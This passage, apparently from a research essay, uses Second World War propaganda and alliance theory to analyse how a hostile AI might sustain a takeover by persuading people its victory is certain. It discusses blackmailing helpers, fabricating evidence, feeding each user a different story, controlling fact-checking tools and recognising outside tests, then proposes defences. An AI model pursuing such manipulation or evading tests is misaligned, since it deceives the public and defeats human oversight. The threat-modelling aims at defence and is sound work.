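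*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers what people could do if they were trapped under a far stronger AI that wanted what they produced. In its model, people threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI does better by taking part of their output than by taking all of it. Colonel Britton's go-slow campaign relied on a weaker version of the same threat. But the threat would be useless against an AI whose machines could produce everything it wanted.

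### How long the impression would have to last

The Germans seem to have gained a delay of a couple of months at most by controlling the news, which was nowhere near enough in a war that lasted almost six years. But it would be more than enough for a coup, in which the decisive change of allegiance might happen in a single meeting. Clymer's imagined takeover lasts about two years, and an AI that depended on false expectations for that long would have to keep renewing them. An audience can tire of this, as it did of the Germans' repeated promises of retaliation.

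Followers who join because they expect victory may leave when they stop expecting it. The political scientist Stephen Walt observed in a note to *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) that if states usually joined the stronger side, empires would grow easily but be fragile, because a minor setback could set off a wave of defections. Threshold models also predict such waves, since each person who leaves gives the next a reason to go. Italy, for example, joined Germany when victory seemed near and surrendered to the Allies in September 1943, when defeat seemed near.

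Some followers, like Joseph Darnand and the hard core of the Milice, had done too much to leave. An AI could try to keep its helpers by drawing them into serious crimes early on, or by blackmailing them. It would then matter little whether they thought it was winning.

### Whether boasting would provoke resistance

Walt argued that governments usually form alliances against a state that threatens them. They judge the threat by the state's power, distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions. The coalition against Germany in the Second World War outspent it on defence by about 4.5 to 1. Walt explained that the alliance was so lopsided because Germany, though weaker, looked more dangerous.

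On this theory, an AI that announced its coming victory would make a serious mistake, because it would look both powerful and hostile. Japan's leaders made a comparable mistake. Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) recounts that they were convinced their alliance with Germany and Italy would deter the United States from opposing them in the Far East.

There is reason to doubt that people would respond to an AI in the same way. Schweller objects that Walt studied only countries that faced a serious threat, which leaves out those that joined an aggressor for profit. Walt himself expected resistance mainly from states that are strong, have allies available and do not think the war is already decided. A propagandist who persuades people that they have no allies and that the war is decided undermines two of those conditions.

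Finally, Walt was writing about governments, which can raise armies in a way that a Dutch clerk in 1940 could not. In France, large-scale armed resistance came long after sympathies had changed, once Germany had begun to lose the war and to conscript young men for labour. People seem to have resisted more when they thought resistance might succeed.

Even so, if Walt is right, an AI would have to be careful about when it started boasting. He attributes the slow response to Hitler in the 1930s to confusion about what Hitler ultimately wanted, which ended as events made his aims clear. People would be similarly slow to respond to an AI whose aims were still unclear, but boasting would end that delay. Boasting might also lead somebody to switch off the computers the AI was running on.

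The need for secrecy is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would spend months advertising its strength. U3, the AI in Clymer's story, keeps its industrial bases hidden. But coup plotters also work in secret until the day they take the radio station, and an AI could do the same. It could also speak through people or invented organisations, as the German Büro Concordia did in 1940 with its supposedly French stations.

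An AI might instead reveal its strength only to the few people whose help it needed. This would be safer, but it would lose much of the effect that Singh describes, because a commander who receives a private message does not know whether the other 99 have received it. With a radio announcement, each commander knows that all the others could have heard it.

### What differs from wartime radio

The AI would have an advantage over German broadcasters, who could not keep their audiences apart. A chatbot can give each of a million people a different account without any of them hearing what the others were told. Even if personal tailoring adds little to persuasion, separating audiences would make contradictions much harder to spot.

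An AI could also make its false claims more convincing by fabricating evidence. The *Völkischer Beobachter* had no film of the Hull harbour fire it invented. An AI could make such a film, along with the harbour master's log and interviews with witnesses. People might learn to distrust all such material, which would protect them from false claims but also make them slow to believe true reports that the AI had suffered a setback.

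The most serious difference is probably that an AI could control the tools people use to check its claims. The Germans could jam the BBC, but they could not change what it said. Someone who doubts a news report today may ask an AI model about it, or rely on one to search and translate. If the AI behind the report also controlled those answers, it would be as if the Germans had written the BBC's bulletins. Outsiders might catch this by testing the system regularly, unless it recognised the tests.

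Another difference favours the AI's opponents. There are many AI developers, so a system controlled by one of them would face rivals with reasons to expose it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes a related effect, in which powerful AIs restrain themselves because the people they rob can move to a rival. It assumes that people can leave and that the rivals do not collude. Rival AIs trained on similar material might also make the same errors, which would make them less independent than they appear.

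The AI would also start without an occupying army, so if people stopped believing it, it could not fall back on police and firing squads as the Germans did. Automated weapons could change that. Davidson warns that military robots might be programmed to obey one person, and whoever controlled them could frighten people without persuading them of anything.

It is also unclear whether people would resent an AI as they resented the Germans. An AI that was useful to people and made no obvious demands on them would not give them grievances like requisitions and labour call-ups.

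### What the war suggests about defence

One war is a very small sample. People in France, Norway and the Netherlands were following the same battles, so the three countries are not separate tests of what a claim of victory can do. Germany also lost, which makes its propaganda look emptier than it did at the time. If Moscow had fallen in 1941, historians might now see Dietrich's announcement as only slightly premature. Finally, all the evidence concerns human propagandists, whose aims their audiences roughly understood. This history can help researchers choose which defences to test against AI, but it can't show that those defences would work.

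A developer or government could follow the BBC's policy of reporting defeats. If it had previously admitted to failures, the public would be more likely to believe it when it said it had contained a dangerous system. It would have to start well before the crisis, as the BBC did, and accept that the admissions would make it look weaker in the meantime. Honesty would also help the AI if the AI really was winning.

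People also need a way to find out what others really think that one operator can't easily fake. Online polls are poorly suited to this because AI personas could answer them. Interviews in person and meetings of people who know each other are slower, but faking the thousandth takes almost as much effort as faking the first, so Edmond's economies of scale do not apply. A crowd like the one that strolled through Marseille in July 1942 would also be hard to fake. The risk, as Barioux saw in 1944, is that publishing what people think can sway opinion. If most people had given up, an honest count would discourage the rest.

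Officials can also decide in advance not to act on what others appear to be doing. In the coup example, 90 of the 100 commanders would go along if they expected at least 60 to do so. If 41 of those 90 were publicly bound to ignore any change of command until they had confirmed it face to face, no more than 59 commanders could go along at first. The other 49 would then know that an announcement that 70 had gone along was false.
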